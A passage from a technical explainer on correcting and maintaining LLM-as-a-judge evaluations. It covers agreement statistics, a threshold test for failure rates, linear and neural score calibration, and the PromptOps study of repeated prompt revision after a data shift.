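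High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels. Suppose 95% of replies are good, and a judge fails 5% of replies at random. It agrees with people 90.5% of the time and reports the correct pass rate on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which replies are good, so it saves no labels. High agreement also leaves room for bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of each model's outputs can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10.

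Accounting for the judge's uncertainty helps a little. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the possible answers, instead of its single best answer, the savings in human labels increased for every model. They slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

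### Testing a product against a limit

Some teams only want to know whether the failure rate is below an acceptable level and don't need a precise pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test converts the acceptable failure rate to the judge's scale, then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Suppose a shop accepts at most 10% bad replies. The old judge flags 80% of bad replies and 10% of good ones, so a chatbot exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

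0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.10 = 0.17

The shop has 10,000 judged replies but only 200 human labels, 20 of them for bad replies. To keep the risk of approving an unacceptable chatbot at about 5%, the test lowers the threshold from 17% to about 13.3%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 4.8%. A test using only the 200 labels would approve a chatbot with up to 6.5% bad replies in the sample, so adding 10,000 verdicts from this judge makes it harder for a good chatbot to pass.

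The old judge's false alarms are the main problem. When failures are rare, most replies are good, so even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate matters a lot. By Feng and colleagues' formula, if 5% of replies are bad, a judge that flags 90% of bad replies and 1% of good ones would do better than the labels alone, but one that flags only 80% of bad replies and the same 1% of good ones would not.

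Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies support this. An accurate judge improved the test, and tests based on PPI were usually more likely to approve an acceptable model. All the practical methods did worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. Estimating those rates has the advantage of showing a team what kind of mistake the judge makes. Feng and colleagues warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to measure its error rates, because the chosen judge may have done well on them by luck.

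### Calibrating continuous scores

Scores from 1 to 5 need a different correction. The simplest matches a new judge's average and spread to people's scores on a fixed set of anchors:

corrected score = human average + (judge's score − judge's average) × human SD / judge's SD

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends this for every new judge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) goes further and matches the whole distribution of scores, treating them as ordered ratings. However, a judge that scored outputs at random could have the right average and spread after the conversion and still be wrong about nearly every output.

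Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compares methods that learn from pairs of scores for the same output. One fits a straight line:

corrected score = α + β × judge's score

With 100 labelled items, α was 1.10 and β was 0.86, so a score of 3 became 3.68. The other method fits a curve with a small neural network. Morandi tested both on another 200 items.

| Method | Labelled items | Error in the average | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | Mismatch in distribution (0 is none) |
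|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Both methods removed most of the error in the average with 100 labels. More labels improved the neural network further but didn't help the straight line, because it can't fit a curve. The paper says in one place that the straight line was more accurate on single items with 100 labels, but its results show that the neural network was slightly more accurate.

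Morandi recommends the straight line for 50 to 100 labels and the neural network for 1,000 or more. If the line's slope, β, may be below about 0.3, the judge's scores have little relation to the human ones, and the team should fix the prompt instead of correcting the scores. Neither method is meant to reorder outputs, so calibration can't restore a ranking that a new judge has changed.

These results come from an artificial judge. Morandi took GPT-4's scores as the correct ones and used a formula to distort them into a stricter judge's scores. The formula included a curve that a straight line can't fit, which gave the neural network a nonlinear pattern to learn. The study therefore doesn't show how many human labels it would take to correct a real judge's scores.

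Corrections for continuous scores, like error rates, don't transfer safely between tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each domain and each measure. It also found that corrections were dependable only for measures on which human raters were consistent. For the others, the correction depended on who the raters were.

### PromptOps: revising the prompt repeatedly

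If the judge makes too many mistakes on single outputs, the team can use its labels to revise the prompt. Most research on automatic prompt revision does this once, on a fixed dataset. *PromptOps* studies a judge whose prompt changes repeatedly as new labels arrive. It has a loop with five steps:

1. The judge scores each item, and the software stores the score with the human rating.
2. A controller decides when to revise the prompt.
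3. A dispatcher chooses one or more optimisers, which are methods for improving prompts.
4. A sample selector chooses the past items that the optimiser can learn from and test on.
5. The optimiser proposes a new prompt, or keeps the current one if it finds nothing better.

The study compared five optimisers, alone and in sequence:

| Optimiser | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A model reviews past mistakes and rewrites the prompt, and the software keeps versions that do well on different items |
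| SIMBA | Each step adds a rule or updates the graded examples in the prompt |
| Rubric Synthesis | A stronger model writes 12 candidate rubrics, half of them from scratch, and the rest of the prompt stays the same |
| Simulated annealing | The software adds, removes or swaps one graded example at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) | The software uses earlier trials to predict which graded examples will work best |

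The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 26B, rated bias, toxicity and personalisation in German and English shop-chatbot conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Each stream had 500 conversation turns. The starting prompt came from G-Eval, and under the standard schedule the prompt was revised after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

In a first comparison of 23 setups without a deliberate shift, the best had a mean absolute error of about 0.5 points with both judges. The best setup for GPT was SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis, while for Gemma it was SIMBA alone. Using more tokens didn't always help. With Gemma, a larger version of SIMBA used 26.3 million tokens and did no better than one that used 18.7 million.

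### Recovery after a shift

The researchers then changed the mix of conversations abruptly after item 214, without changing the judge model. They tested six setups per judge, each on nine streams. The table shows how much revising the prompt reduced the median error compared with the original prompt, for some of the setups on one type of stream. Negative numbers mean the revised prompt had a higher median error.

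| Judge and optimiser | Just before the shift (%) | Just after (%) | After the next revision (%) | After the last revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, medium Rubric Synthesis | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 57.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 34.0 |
| Gemma, large Rubric Synthesis | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma, large TPE | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
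| Gemma, medium SIMBA | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |

Across all the streams, all 12 setups lost some of their advantage over the original prompt immediately after the shift. By the end, all 12 were again clearly better than the original prompt, though most had not regained their full advantage. Part of the drop in the GPT rows occurred because the new conversations suited the original prompt better, reducing its error from roughly 0.85 to 0.6 points.

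No optimiser was best throughout. With GPT, Rubric Synthesis was among the best before the shift but did worse than the original prompt immediately after it. GEPA followed by TPE held up best just after the shift, but SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis had the lowest error at the end.

A revision can also increase the error. On another type of stream, medium Rubric Synthesis with GPT had an error of 0.36 before the shift and 1.10 after it. The error rose to 1.33 after the next revision, about twice that of the original prompt, and fell to 0.44 only after the last one. A likely reason is that the software tested each new prompt on the previous batch of items. For the revision after item 265, that batch was items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. A team that revises its prompt after a change should therefore test the new version on recent outputs as well as old ones.

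The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 items reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. They tested this with two optimisers, on one judge and one type of stream.

| When to revise | Overall error, GEPA | Overall error, Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 items, error of 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 items, error of 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
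| Last 50 items, error of 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 items, error of 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The most sensitive rule had the lowest overall error for both optimisers, but it also revised the prompt most often, which costs more. With GEPA, it didn't consistently beat the other rules after the shift. The least sensitive rule did better than the fixed schedule with GEPA but worse with Rubric Synthesis. The gain with GEPA may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper gives 0.55 for the fixed schedule.

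All these results depend on unusually good feedback. The software received human ratings for every item as soon as the judge had scored it, so the last prompt drew on 417 labelled items. A team with that many labels would have little need for a judge. Real feedback is scarce, late and often contradictory, and the study doesn't show how well the loop would work with it.

### Keeping scores comparable after a revision

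Revising the prompt changes the judge, so scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable. The standard PromptOps schedule could produce seven versions of the judge over 500 items.

The team therefore has to treat each revision like a new judge. It should give the prompt a version number and have the old and new versions score the same stored outputs, to measure how much the revision shifts the scores. If the team corrects its scores, it also needs new error rates. It has to recalculate the baseline for its anchors too, or its own edit may set off Li's alarm.

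A team can't use the same labels to revise a prompt and to measure how good the new version is, because the optimiser chose that version for doing well on those labels. With 300 new labels, a team might use 100 to revise the prompt and keep 200 to measure the new version. If those 200 are a random sample of current outputs, the team can also use them with PPI to correct the product's average score. A team with only 50 labels is probably better off leaving the prompt alone and correcting the average, unless the labels reveal an obvious gap in the rubric.
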